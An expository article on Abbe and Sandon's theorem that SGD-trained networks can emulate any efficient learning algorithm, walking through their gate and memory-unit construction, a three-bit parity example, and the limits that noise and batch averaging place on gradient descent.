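# Can SGD-trained networks emulate any efficient learning algorithm, and does that make their training unpredictable?

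## What it means for training to emulate a learning algorithm

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Most training uses some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one example or a small batch at a time and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on it. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020) that SGD, on a suitably built network, can reproduce what any reasonably fast learning algorithm does. The theorem belongs to computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies which rules machines can learn from examples and how much time and data they need to do so.

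### Learning as the rewriting of a memory

In the theorem, a learning algorithm receives labelled examples one at a time. Each example consists of an input X, here a string of n bits, and a label Y, here a single bit. For instance, X might record n yes-or-no features of an email, and Y might record whether the email was spam. After T examples, the algorithm receives one more input without its label and must predict the label.

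The algorithm carries information from the examples to its final answer only through a memory. For each example, it computes the memory's new contents from the old contents and the example. At the end, it computes its answer from the memory and a new input. Abbe and Sandon observe that any algorithm that learns from samples must work this way. This format excludes very little, since an algorithm that needs all its data at once can store every example as it arrives and process them together at the last step.

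SGD fits the description with the weights as its memory. Before training they hold some starting values, the initialization. Example number i then changes them by the rule

$$W^{(i)} = W^{(i-1)} - \gamma\,\nabla L\big(W^{(i-1)}(X_i),\,Y_i\big).$$

Here $W^{(i-1)}(X_i)$ is the network's output on the new input under the current weights, and the loss L measures how far that output is from the label, for instance by the squared difference. The gradient ∇L contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate γ sets the size of the step. For example, a network might have a single weight w that multiplies the input. With w = 0.5, an input of 1, a label of 1 and squared loss, the slope is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.6.

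The designer of an ordinary learning algorithm can choose any rule for updating the memory. SGD fixes that rule, so the designer instead chooses which neurons connect to which, the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, and the starting weights. Practitioners usually pick the starting weights at random. In *Introduction to Machine Learning (67577) Lecture 10*, Shalev-Shwartz gives a rule of thumb of drawing each weight uniformly from an interval around zero that narrows as the number of connections into the neuron grows. In the universality proofs, by contrast, the designer chooses both the architecture and the starting weights, and "initialization" refers to both.

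Training *emulates* another algorithm when each gradient step on such a network changes the weights just as the other algorithm would have changed its memory on the same example. This is a stronger condition than reaching the same final accuracy. Abbe and Sandon prove that the network can match the other algorithm's accuracy by showing that its training can emulate that algorithm.

*Full gradient descent* uses the same formula, but each step averages the gradient over the whole data distribution, or over a very large batch, so no single example noticeably affects the update. This makes it similar to a statistical query learner, which receives only approximate averages. Training on batches of m examples falls between full gradient descent and SGD, which uses m = 1 in the theorems. The theorems assume a fresh example at every step, whereas practitioners often pass over the same training set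 many times.

### Efficiency, accuracy and what the learner knows beforehand

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient when it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every subset of n bits is not efficient, because it takes 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while n³ is one million. The standard is loose, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps also meets it. It describes how the number of steps grows with n, so we can infer little from it about a single run at a given size. A learner that runs in polynomial time can also read only a polynomial number of examples and use only a polynomial amount of memory.

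A *function distribution* describes the problems a learner may face. It pairs a distribution over inputs with a distribution over the target functions that might label them. One function F is drawn from the second distribution at the start and labels every input. The learner's designer may know both distributions but does not know F. The learner's *accuracy* is the probability that it labels a fresh input correctly, taken over the draw of F, the draw of the inputs and any randomness in the learner.

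For convenience, Abbe and Sandon assume that the two labels are about equally common, so guessing is right about half the time. *Weak learning* then means an accuracy of at least 1/2 + ε, for some ε > 0 that stays fixed as n grows, so 51% at every n is enough. An accuracy of 1/2 + 1/n is too low once n is large. The standard is low because it is used mainly to prove that methods fail. A method that cannot meet it will also fail most stricter standards, including PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires high accuracy, with high probability, for every function in a class. The positive theorem is stronger than a guarantee of weak learning, because it shows that SGD comes within a vanishing margin of whatever accuracy the original algorithm reaches.

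### Parity functions

The standard test case is the *parity function*. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some subset of the n input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. (If bits are written as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the bits in the subset, so parities are also called monomials.) The inputs are uniformly random, every subset is equally likely, and the learner must find the subset without being told which bits are in it.

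Three bits are enough to see how. Suppose the hidden subset consists of the first and third bits. The learner does not know this, and writes s₁, s₂ and s₃ for three unknowns, each equal to 1 if the corresponding bit belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not. It then sees the inputs 110, 011 and 111 with the labels 1, 1 and 0. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
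- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The three examples are therefore enough to determine which of the eight possible subsets is correct.

This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, and *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* presents it as the standard way to learn parities. With n bits, it needs n independent equations. The learner should collect a few more than n examples, because random examples sometimes repeat what earlier ones implied. Abbe and Sandon (2020) put the total at roughly n + log n in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, the longer version of their work. Elimination takes about n³ steps, so parities are efficiently learnable even though the number of candidate subsets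 is exponential.

The method depends heavily on correct labels. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* explains that it works by writing a new input as a sum of old ones and adding up their labels. In the example above, 101 is the sum of 110 and 011, so its label must be 1 + 1 = 0. If each label is wrong with probability 1/4, a sum of s labels is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1). For ten labels this is 49.95%, barely better than a random guess. The paper's algorithm for noisy labels takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), which grows faster than any polynomial. Universality doesn't guarantee that SGD can solve a problem like this unless someone first finds an efficient algorithm for it.

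Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD with a proper initialization learns parities, although it looks badly suited to them even without label noise. They grant that each example reveals very little about the hidden subset and that progress in polynomial time therefore seems unlikely. SGD takes a step on each example and then discards it, rather than keeping a list of equations. It also can't easily approach the answer gradually, because two parity functions whose subsets differ in even one bit agree on exactly half of all inputs, so an almost correct subset predicts no better than chance.

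### Three ways to fall short

A trained network can be wrong for three reasons. There may be no setting of the weights that matches the target well (*approximation error*). A good setting may exist, but a different one fits the finite sample of examples better (*estimation error*). Or a good setting may fit the sample best, but the training procedure does not find it (*optimization error*). Older learning theory dealt mostly with the trade-off between approximation and estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the effect of approximate optimization, which changes the trade-off for large problems.

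Theorists already understood what neural networks can approximate. According to *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a network whose size grows as T(n)² can express every function that a computer can evaluate in time T(n). Each layer of the network holds the state of the computer's memory at one moment, and the connections to the next layer carry out one step of the program. Each step breaks down into the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", which single neurons can perform. For k inputs valued +1 or −1, for example, a neuron can compute "and" by taking the sign of 1 − k + (x₁ + … + xₖ), which is positive only when all the inputs are +1. Polynomial-size networks can therefore express every function that matters for efficient prediction, though expressing every possible function would take exponential size.

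Estimation is not an obstacle either. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that networks of a given shape can label in every possible way. For networks whose neurons output only a sign, the VC dimension grows at most like |E| log |E|, where |E| is the number of connections. So such a network of polynomial size needs only polynomially many examples, if some procedure can find the weights that fit them best.

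That proviso is hard to meet, because finding the weights with the fewest errors on the training examples is *NP-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and almost no one expects a polynomial-time method for such problems. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the result for networks with one hidden layer of only four neurons. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves it for a single neuron of the common ReLU type, which outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to decide whether k sets from a given family can cover a collection of elements. It assigns a weight to each set and a training example to each element, so that a procedure able to find the best weights could also solve set cover. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard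 in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that training two-layer networks remains NP-hard even when the number of inputs is a small constant. The first results of this kind are decades old.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David report that finding even a nearly best fit is also computationally infeasible in general. Switching to a larger network or a different kind of neuron doesn't help either, at least if a certain cryptographic assumption holds, because some functions that small networks express are then hard to learn for any algorithm in any representation. No training method could therefore be universal in the sense of learning everything that a network can express. At most, SGD could learn whatever *some* efficient algorithm learns.

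The NP-hardness results don't rule that out. They concern the worst case, in which the training examples are constructed to encode a hard puzzle, and they imply limits on learning only if the data may follow any distribution. A function distribution that has an efficient learner is a much easier case. Whether SGD could learn such distributions was an open question. Shalev-Shwartz told his students that SGD has no guarantees and can take a long time, but often finds a good solution.

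### Why the target has to be unknown

Whether SGD can learn every efficiently learnable function is a trivial question if the designer can choose the initial weights knowing the target function. If a computer can evaluate that function in polynomial time, the designer can set the weights to compute it before training starts. Abbe and Sandon name two versions of the question that avoid this. In the first, SGD has to learn a given function from initial weights that are random, or at least chosen without regard to the function. In the second, the designer chooses the initial weights but doesn't know the target function, which is drawn at random from a distribution of functions.

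They work mainly on the second version, which is more permissive, so an impossibility proof for it rules out more. For parities, if no initialization lets a method learn a randomly drawn subset, then random starting weights will not let it learn a typical fixed subset either, because random weights treat all input bits alike. A positive result tells us little about a network with random weights, because a designer who knows that the target will be some parity can build Gaussian elimination into the network and leave only the subset to be found.

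*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), an earlier preprint of the same project, already contained the claim. In the 2020 version, if some polynomial-time algorithm learns a function distribution from samples, then SGD can train some polynomial-size network to essentially the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. This network can be constructed in polynomial time without knowing the target. Its weight updates emulate the algorithm, even with a small amount of noise in every step.

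If training can carry out any efficient computation, then a method that could predict the result of training for every network could also predict the output of every efficient program. For many programs, nobody knows how to do that with much less computation than running them. Does predicting the result of training therefore take as much computation as the training itself, or is that true only for specially built networks, unusual data, or exact predictions?

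## How a network can be built to run any learning algorithm

Abbe and Sandon prove universality by construction. For any efficient learning algorithm, they describe a network in which some neurons do the algorithm's computing and some weights hold its memory. SGD then has to update the memory correctly without changing the other weights. This is hard because a gradient step ordinarily changes almost every weight in a network, including the weights used for computing.

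### The theorem and the order of its choices

Abbe and Sandon state in Theorem 1 that if a polynomial-time algorithm learns a function distribution, specified for each input size n, with some accuracy α, then SGD can reach accuracy α − o(1) using some network of polynomial size, some learning rate γ and a polynomial number of steps T. The o(1) term is a drop in accuracy that shrinks to zero as n grows. They make the same claim in the mathematics journal version, *Polynomial-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2023).

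The function distribution is chosen first and the learning algorithm second. The network, its starting weights, γ and T are chosen third, so they may depend on the algorithm and on anything its designer knew about the distribution. The target function F is then drawn at random, and the examples come last. For parities, one network with one set of starting weights therefore has to work for all 2ⁿ possible subsets.

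A NeurIPS reviewer of Abbe and Sandon's paper doubted that "universal" was the right word for this. The reviewer wrote that, ideally, the network and its initialization would depend on neither the algorithm nor the problem. Theorem 1 doesn't meet that standard, though a corollary described below comes close.

The theorem also adds two random bits to each input, both unrelated to the target. A network with given weights always produces the same output for the same input, so any randomness has to come from the data. One bit supplies randomness to algorithms that make random choices. An algorithm that needs many random bits can use extra steps to copy them into memory one at a time, ignoring the rest of the input during those steps. The other bit solves a problem with how SGD learns from correct answers, which comes up once the memory is in place.

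### Gates that survive training

A circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates can carry out any efficient computation, so it can compute the learning algorithm's next memory and its answer. Each gate can be a single neuron. But if we train a network containing this circuit, SGD would normally shift the gates' weights, and after enough steps the gates would stop computing the correct outputs.

Abbe and Sandon prevent this with a special activation function, the function that each neuron applies to its total input:

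$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } x > 3/2 \\ x^3 & \text{if } -1 < x < 1 \\ -2 & \text{if } x < -3/2 \end{cases}$$

In the two gaps, f can follow any smooth curve that never decreases. The gates depend mainly on f being completely flat above 3/2 and below −3/2.

SGD leaves an edge's weight unchanged when the total input to the neuron it feeds falls in a flat region of f. To compute the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, SGD multiplies three numbers: the value that arrives along the edge, the slope of f at the neuron's total input, and the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. In a flat region, the slope of f is zero, so the product is zero however wrong the network's answer was. No slope passes back through the neuron to earlier edges either.

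So the gates only need weights that always keep them in the flat regions. Abbe and Sandon represent "true" as 2 and "false" as −2, and use one neuron, called the constant vertex, that always outputs 1.

| Gate | Weights from the gate's inputs | Weight from the constant vertex | Possible total inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | −1 | none | 2, −2 |
| AND | 1 and 1 | −2 | 2, −2, −6 |
| OR | 1 and 1 | 2 | 6, 2, −2 |

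For example, if one input to an AND gate is true and the other is false, the total is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and f(−2) = −2, which means "false". Every total in the table has an absolute value of at least 2, which is above 3/2. Gates that read the raw input bits or the memory receive numbers other than ±2, so their weights need rescaling, but they otherwise work the same way.

A circuit of these gates forms what Abbe and Sandon call the computation component. Training never alters it because its neurons stay in flat regions, where they don't learn. In most networks this would be a problem, but here the designer wants it.

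### How one weight stores one bit

The memory must be stored in weights that change only when the algorithm updates them. Each bit of memory gets its own edge, with a positive weight representing 0 and a negative weight representing 1.

The edge belongs to a small subnetwork, the memory unit. The edge runs from a neuron that always outputs 2 to a second neuron, whose output therefore has the same sign as the edge's weight. The computation component reads the bit from this second neuron. The signal then passes through a third neuron and splits into two equally strong branches that lead to the network's output, where one raises the output and the other lowers it.

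Each branch has a middle neuron that also receives an edge from a control vertex, which the computation component sets to 0 or 2. When the control vertex is 2, its input to the middle neuron exactly cancels the input arriving along the branch, so the neuron's total input is 0. Since f(x) = x³ near zero, the neuron's output and slope are then both 0. This blocks the branch, so no signal passes forward through it and no gradient passes back. When the control vertex is 0, it has no effect and the branch is open.

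The construction uses a cube because f has to be flat at exactly zero, so that the weights in a blocked branch don't change, but must still let other small signals through. A straight line through zero would pass signals but would have no flat point. The control vertices have total inputs of 0 or 2, where f is also flat, so the edges leading to them never change.

Now suppose that a branch is open and the network gives a wrong answer. The network writes the labels 0 and 1 as −1 and +1, and the design ensures that its output is always exactly −1 or +1. Every wrong answer is therefore wrong by exactly 2, and so the gradient has a known size. The designer can then choose a learning rate for which the step is exactly twice the weight:

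$$w - \gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = w - 2w = -w.$$

The weight changes sign and the bit flips.

One complication is that the open path from the first neuron to the output has six edges, and SGD changes all of them. The same learning rate has to flip every one. Five cubing neurons lie between the first edge and the last, so the path contributes

$$C = (2w_1)^{243}\, w_2^{81}\, w_3^{27}\, w_4^{9}\, w_5^{3}\, w_6$$

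to the total input of the output neuron. The slope of C with respect to the i-th weight is C · 3^(6−i)/wᵢ. For one learning rate to produce a step of 2wᵢ on every edge, wᵢ² has to be proportional to 3^(6−i). Each weight must therefore be smaller than the one before it by a factor of √3, and Abbe and Sandon set the starting weights in just that way.

The path's even number of edges also helps. When the first two weights both change sign, the signal at the third neuron does not change, and the next two pairs of weights work the same way. After the flip, the unit therefore works as it did before, except that the neuron where the computation component reads the bit has the opposite sign. The bit can flip again as often as the algorithm requires.

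A gradient step normally makes the network's answer to the current example a little better. Here, SGD still moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but the step is so large that the weight overshoots and lands on its mirror image. If the same branches stayed open, the answer after the step would be as wrong as before. Any improvement comes later, when the computation component reads the new memory and opens different branches.

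The output neuron's only inputs are the memory units, so the network also has to produce its answers through them. Each open branch contributes +1/M or −1/M, where M is a whole number that the designer chooses. To output +1, the computation component opens the upward branch in exactly M units. If the algorithm's update changes fewer than M bits of its memory, the network uses spare units, whose contents don't matter, to bring the total to M. If the answer is wrong, all M units flip, which writes the update to the real memory, and if it is right, none of them flip.

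M has to be huge because a small signal becomes extremely small after passing through several cubing neurons, so it takes a great many branches to add up to 1. Abbe and Sandon calculate that M is always at least 10⁷⁹, close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because 10⁷⁹ does not grow with n, the network still counts as polynomial in size. They add that a gentler activation function, which raises small inputs to the power 11/9 rather than 3, would reduce the minimum to about 1,000.

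### Learning from correct answers

In this design the memory can change only when the network answers wrongly. With squared loss, the slope is zero at a correct answer, so no weight changes. The same is true of any loss that is lowest when the output equals the label.

If the network always gave its best answer, it would learn only from the examples it got wrong. This would be harmless for an algorithm that updates only after mistakes, but most don't work that way. An algorithm that works on random examples is not guaranteed to work when it learns only from its mistakes, because those are not a random sample of the data.

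A second difficulty is that the new contents of the memory usually depend on the label, which is not an input to the network. The label enters only through the loss, after the network has computed its output and set the control vertices. The computation component therefore has to determine what to write before the label is available.

Abbe and Sandon solve both problems with a random guess. During the learning phase, the network uses one of the random input bits as a guess at the label. The computation component determines what the memory should contain if the guess is right and sets the control vertices to write it. The network then outputs the opposite of the guess. The output is therefore wrong only when the guess is right, and because the gradient step changes the memory only when the output is wrong, it writes only contents computed from the true label.

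The guess is right with probability 1/2, whatever the example and its label, so every example has the same chance of entering the memory. The emulated algorithm therefore receives a random sample from the original distribution, at half the rate. Emulating a deterministic algorithm takes about twice as many examples as running it directly. A randomized algorithm may also need about two more examples for each random bit it uses.

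The guesses could be wrong many times in a row, which is one reason the theorem allows a small loss of accuracy. Abbe and Sandon's proof lets training run for n times as many examples as the original algorithm needs, and by then the algorithm has almost certainly received enough examples. The memory includes a count of the examples written so far. When the count reaches the number the algorithm needs, the computation component stops guessing, outputs the algorithm's answer to each new input, and no longer changes the real memory.

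The network could instead output a value between the two labels, such as 1/2. This would never exactly match the label, so every example would change the weights. But with an output of 1/2, the change after a label of +1 would be a third as large as the change after a label of −1, and in the opposite direction, so the weights would no longer simply flip. Abbe and Sandon prefer the guess here, though they use the in-between output when they add noise.

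The first preprint, *Provable limitations of deep learning*, already contained the main ideas. Its network has an edge for each bit of memory, two paths from each of those edges to the output, and an output set to the opposite of a guess. The preprint notes that emulation is easiest to prove if the network doesn't have to be "normal" and the learning rate doesn't have to be low.

### Learning a parity function on three bits

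Parity on three bits is small enough to follow from beginning to end. Suppose again that the hidden subset consists of the first and third bits, so that the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Abbe and Sandon describe a network for parities that collects examples until every possible input is a sum of stored ones. (Such bit-by-bit sums are also called XOR.)

The memory has room for n examples of n + 1 bits each, including the label. For n = 3 this is 12 bits, and a counter for the number of stored examples takes 2 more. All 14 bits start at 0.

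For each new input, the computation component checks whether the input is a sum of stored inputs. If it is, the network outputs the sum of their labels. If it isn't, the network guesses and tries to store the example.

| Input | Sum of stored inputs? | Guess | Output | True label | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | stores 100 with label 1 |
| 011 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
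| 011 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | stores 011 with label 1 |
| 111 | 100 + 011 | – | 0 | 0 | none |
| 110 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | stores 110 with label 1 |
| 101 | 011 + 110 | – | 0 | 0 | none |

In the first row, the memory is empty and the guess is 1. The computation component prepares to write 100 and the label 1 into the first slot, changing it from 0000 to 1001, and to change the counter from 00 to 01. Three memory units have to flip, so it opens a branch in each of them and in M − 3 spare units. The guess is 1, so the network outputs 0, and all of these branches push the output down to −1. The true label is 1, so the answer is wrong, and the gradient step reverses the signs of the weights along the open branches. The memory now holds the first example.

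In the second row, the guess is 0, so the computation component prepares to store 011 with the label 0, and the network outputs 1. The true label is 1, so the loss and every slope are zero, and the incorrect example is not stored in memory. But the network also learns nothing from a valid example and has to wait for another it can use. In this run, the same input happens to come up again, and this time the guess is right.

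After the fifth row, the memory holds 100, 011 and 110, each with the label 1. Every three-bit input is a sum of some of these. The last input, 101, is new, but the network adds the labels stored with 011 and 110 and correctly outputs 0. From now on the network answers every input correctly and its real memory never changes. Abbe and Sandon estimate that a network of this kind needs about 2n examples to reach that point.

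All three stored examples have the label 1. The network could always guess 1 instead of guessing at random, and it would then store only examples labelled 1. This works for parities because those examples are enough to build every input by addition. If the hidden subset is empty, no example has the label 1, so the network stores nothing and correctly outputs 0 every time. Abbe and Sandon note that parities don't need the extra random bits.

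A learner needs about n² bits of memory to learn parities from polynomially many examples, even though n bits are enough to write down the hidden subset. Abbe and Sandon combine their result with Ran Raz's theorem on this memory requirement to show that a network with many fewer than n²/log n edges, whose weights have limited precision, cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples. A network that small can still *represent* any parity function, but it doesn't have enough memory to work out which one fits the examples.

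In this example, predicting all of the network's final weights is much harder than predicting what the trained network will do. The weights depend on every random bit used during training, because different guesses would have left different examples in memory, or the same ones in a different order. But once the stored examples are sufficient, the network computes the parity of the first and third bits, whichever examples they are. Anyone who knows how the network works can predict this behaviour without training it, by running Gaussian elimination on the data.

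### One starting network for many learning algorithms

So far, each learning algorithm needs its own network. Corollary 1 in Abbe and Sandon largely removes this dependence. For each number c, it shows that a single network with a single set of starting weights can learn every function distribution that some algorithm can learn with at most nᶜ examples and at most nᶜ steps of computing per example. The designer needs to know c, but not the distribution or the algorithm.

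The trick is to emulate an algorithm that tries out other algorithms. Abbe and Sandon describe it in four steps:

1. List every program that is at most log log n bits long.
2. Train all of them side by side on nᶜ examples, and interrupt any program that takes more than nᶜ steps on an example.
3. Test them on another nᶜ examples, and count a program as wrong whenever it runs out of time.
4. Keep the function learned by the most accurate program.

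This procedure is a learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so the construction turns it into a network. The procedure works because any given learning algorithm has a fixed length, while log log n grows slowly but without limit, so the list includes the algorithm once n is large enough. The procedure may select a different program, but only one that does about as well on the test. Because the list contains only about log n programs, nᶜ test examples are enough to measure each program's accuracy closely.

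The extra computing time is modest, because the network runs about log n programs instead of one. But n has to be extremely large before the list includes programs of useful length. With logarithms to base 2, an input size of one million allows only the roughly thirty programs of at most four bits. A ten-bit program is included only when n reaches 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. Gaussian elimination takes at least a few hundred bits in any ordinary programming language, and for a 300-bit program, n must have more than 10⁸⁹ digits.

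Listing more programs would help somewhat. There are only about 2n programs of up to log n bits, so running them all would still take polynomial time, and a 10-bit program would then be included at n = 1,024. But a 300-bit program would not be included until n was about 10⁹⁰. The designer could also invent a programming language in which a chosen learner can be written as a very short program, but that amounts to building the learner in by hand, which the corollary was supposed to avoid.

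Abbe and Sandon also give a second version with a looser budget, which limits only the learner's memory and the time it takes to compute an answer once it has learned. The learner may need any polynomial number of examples, and the designer doesn't have to know how many. The network compares the programs after training on one example, then on two, then on four, and so on. It has no way to detect when learning is finished, so it never entirely stops learning. It keeps a count of its wrong answers, and whenever the count reaches a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16, …), it tries to learn from the next example. The rest of the time it gives its best answer. As the squares get further apart, the attempts to learn cause fewer and fewer errors. This roughly squares the number of examples needed, so a function that would take n³ examples takes about n⁶.

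The corollary largely resolves the reviewer's objection about the order of choices, though only for enormous n. It also makes forecasting look harder in principle. A forecaster who knows the architecture, starting weights and learning rate of a network built for one algorithm knows which algorithm training will run. With the universal network, the same starting point can lead to a parity function, or to anything else that a short and fast enough program can learn, depending on the data.

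### How far this is from ordinary training

Almost every part of the construction differs from what practitioners do. The designer sets every starting weight for a purpose and replaces the usual activation functions with one chosen for its flat regions. Many neurons also have no *bias* (the weight on an edge from the constant vertex), though most networks give every neuron one. Even the smallest version of the network has more than 10⁷⁹ memory units, so nobody could build it.

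The learning rate is just as unusual. Practitioners usually want steps small enough to lower the loss gradually, but here each step has to overshoot. The theorem as stated has a learning rate that shrinks to zero as n grows, but in the detailed proof the learning rate grows almost in proportion to the size of the emulated circuit. Even at the smallest permitted size, Abbe and Sandon's formula gives a value of about 10⁷⁵, because the slopes along the memory paths are so tiny. They sketch how one might use smaller steps and a more reasonable network, but they don't work out the details.

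Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable" and describe emulation as "much less efficient than just running the algorithm directly". In the conference version, they write, "In a practical setting, there may be no reason to use our SGD replacement". One reviewer also found the network complex and doubted whether the result has any bearing on networks used in practice.

The construction therefore gives no reason to think that an ordinary network contains a hidden program of this kind, or that SGD would assemble one from random weights. Abbe and Sandon's more limited conclusion is that if some efficient algorithm can learn a function distribution, no one can prove that neural networks trained by SGD must fail on it, unless the proof also restricts the architecture, the starting weights or how training computes its gradients.

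## How noise, precision and batch size limit the result

The emulating network works by flipping weights between exact values, but Abbe and Sandon prove in Theorem 2 that it can tolerate some error. If the emulated algorithm uses t examples, every weight may shift by up to 1/(n²t) at every step, and a suitable polynomial-size network still loses only a vanishing amount of accuracy compared with the algorithm. For n = 50 and t = 100, each shift can be as large as 4 millionths. Even if all the shifts to a weight are in the same direction, they add up to at most 1/n² over the whole run, or 0.0004 here.

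In the example, a weight with this tolerance needs only about 18 binary digits after the point, and in general the number of digits grows like log n. So the construction doesn't depend on storing unlimited information in the far digits of a weight. The learning rate also stays constant as n grows, and the designer can keep all the weights below a fixed bound.

With the same amount of noise, training that averages its gradients over all the data cannot be universal, whatever the architecture or starting weights. For example, it cannot efficiently learn parities, which other algorithms can.

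### Why averages hide a parity

A *statistical query (SQ) learner*, a model that Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, learns from approximate averages over the data distribution instead of individual examples. In each of k rounds, it chooses a function Φ of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within some tolerance τ of Φ's average. For example, the average could be the fraction of emails that contain a certain word and are spam. After the last round, it outputs a predictor. The tolerance reflects sampling error, since an average estimated from about 1/τ² examples is off by about τ.

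Suppose again that the hidden subset consists of the first and third bits. With bits and labels written as +1 and −1, the label is x₁x₃. If a learner queries the average of the label times x₁, it gets the average of x₃, which is zero. The average is also zero for the label times x₂ or times x₁x₂. Only multiplying the label by x₁x₃ gives an average of 1, and the learner has to guess the subset before it can query that product.

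Cleverer queries don't help much. Any query splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part of the form g(X)·Y, whose average is the correlation between g and the hidden parity. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of g's correlations with all 2ⁿ of them add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. For all the others, the learner may receive the same answer it would get if the labels were random. With n = 50 and τ = 0.001, a million queries can rule out at most 10¹² of the 10¹⁵ possible parities, or about one in a thousand.

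Full gradient descent with noise runs into the same problem. With squared loss, the slope for a weight w on one example is

$$2f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} - 2Y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w},$$

where f is the network's output. Only the second term contains the label. Averaged over all inputs, it becomes the correlation between ∂f/∂w and the hidden parity, and for a typical subset of 50 bits this is smaller than the slope itself by a factor of about 2²⁵, or 30 million. On a single example nothing cancels, so the second term keeps its full size. SGD can therefore store the example and combine it with others later, as Gaussian elimination requires.

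### Cross-predictability and junk flow

Abbe and Sandon extend this reasoning to other function distributions by measuring how much two randomly drawn target functions resemble each other. They define the *cross-predictability* as

$$\mathrm{CP}_\infty = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big(\mathbb{E}_X\,F(X)F'(X)\Big)^2,$$

where F and F′ are independent draws from the distribution of targets. The inner average is the correlation between the two functions, and squaring it prevents positive and negative correlations from cancelling. If there is only one possible target, CP is 1. For parities over all subsets it is 2⁻ⁿ, because two draws coincide with probability 2⁻ⁿ and are otherwise uncorrelated. For random monomials of degree k, meaning parities of exactly k bits, it is one divided by the number of ways to choose k bits from n.

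A step that averages over m examples measures the correlation only on those examples. Two unrelated functions usually agree on slightly more or less than half of a finite batch, which adds about 1/m to the average squared correlation. With m = 1, the correlation is the single product F(X)F′(X), which is always +1 or −1, so its square is 1.

Earlier work on SQ learners used a different measure, the *statistical dimension*, which counts how many nearly uncorrelated functions a class contains, regardless of how likely each is to be drawn. Abbe and Sandon describe a class that contains all 2ⁿ parities and about 2^(n²) functions that equal the first input bit on all but n inputs. The parities make its statistical dimension very large, but a function drawn uniformly from the class is almost certainly one of the others, which are easy to learn, so the cross-predictability is close to 1.

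Their limit on gradient descent also depends on how strongly training can push the weights at all. To measure this, they consider a run in which coin flips replace the labels. The *junk flow* is the gradient that accumulates in that run:

$$\mathrm{JF} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|G_t\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here Gₜ is the gradient on one junk example at step t, multiplied by the learning rate. The junk flow JF depends on the network and its starting weights but not on the target. If the network has |E| weights and the gradient can move each by at most A per step, JF is at most T√|E|·A.

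Now suppose that every step uses m fresh examples and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Theorem 3 in the NeurIPS version states that, up to a term that vanishes when the labels are balanced,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{JF}}{\sigma}\left(\frac1m + \mathrm{CP}_\infty\right)^{1/4}.$$

The proof compares training on the real labels with training on junk labels, where no network can beat chance. At each step the two runs differ only in their average gradients, and the noise partly conceals this difference. Abbe and Sandon divide the size of the difference by σ to bound how well the runs can be told apart after one step, then add up these bounds over all T steps. The difference is small when the gradients are small, which JF measures, or when the possible targets are nearly uncorrelated, which CP measures. If the final weights of the two runs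 are nearly indistinguishable, the network trained on real labels can't be much better than the one trained on junk labels.

For random monomials of degree 10 on 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁰ ways to choose the ten bits, so CP is about 10⁻¹⁰. The last factor is then about 0.003 with an infinite batch and 0.1 with 10,000 examples per step. With a single example per step it is 1, and the bound usually exceeds 100% accuracy, so it gives no limit. This is consistent with the fact that SGD on the right network can learn these functions.

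The bound is much weaker than these factors suggest, because JF/σ can be large. For a network of 10,000 weights trained for 1,000 steps, with σ equal to a thousandth of A, the general estimate of JF gives a JF/σ of up to 10⁸. The bound then rules out accuracies above 60% only if 1/m + CP is below 10⁻³⁶, which requires parities on at least 120 bits and batches of more than 10³⁶ examples. The estimate of JF is too high if most slopes stay far below A, but the theorem is still more useful for large n than for a particular small network.

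If the network's size, the number of steps, A and 1/σ are all at most polynomial in n, full gradient descent can learn random monomials of degree k only if k stays constant as n grows. A constant k is also sufficient, because the designer can then include every possible monomial in the first layer.

Even an infinite batch would not be enough to prevent learning if training had no noise or the network had no size limit. Abbe and Sandon point out that without noise, a designer could start parts of the network at local maxima of the loss, where tiny differences in the gradient would grow over time. With no limit on size, a designer could build a separate section of the network for every possible target.

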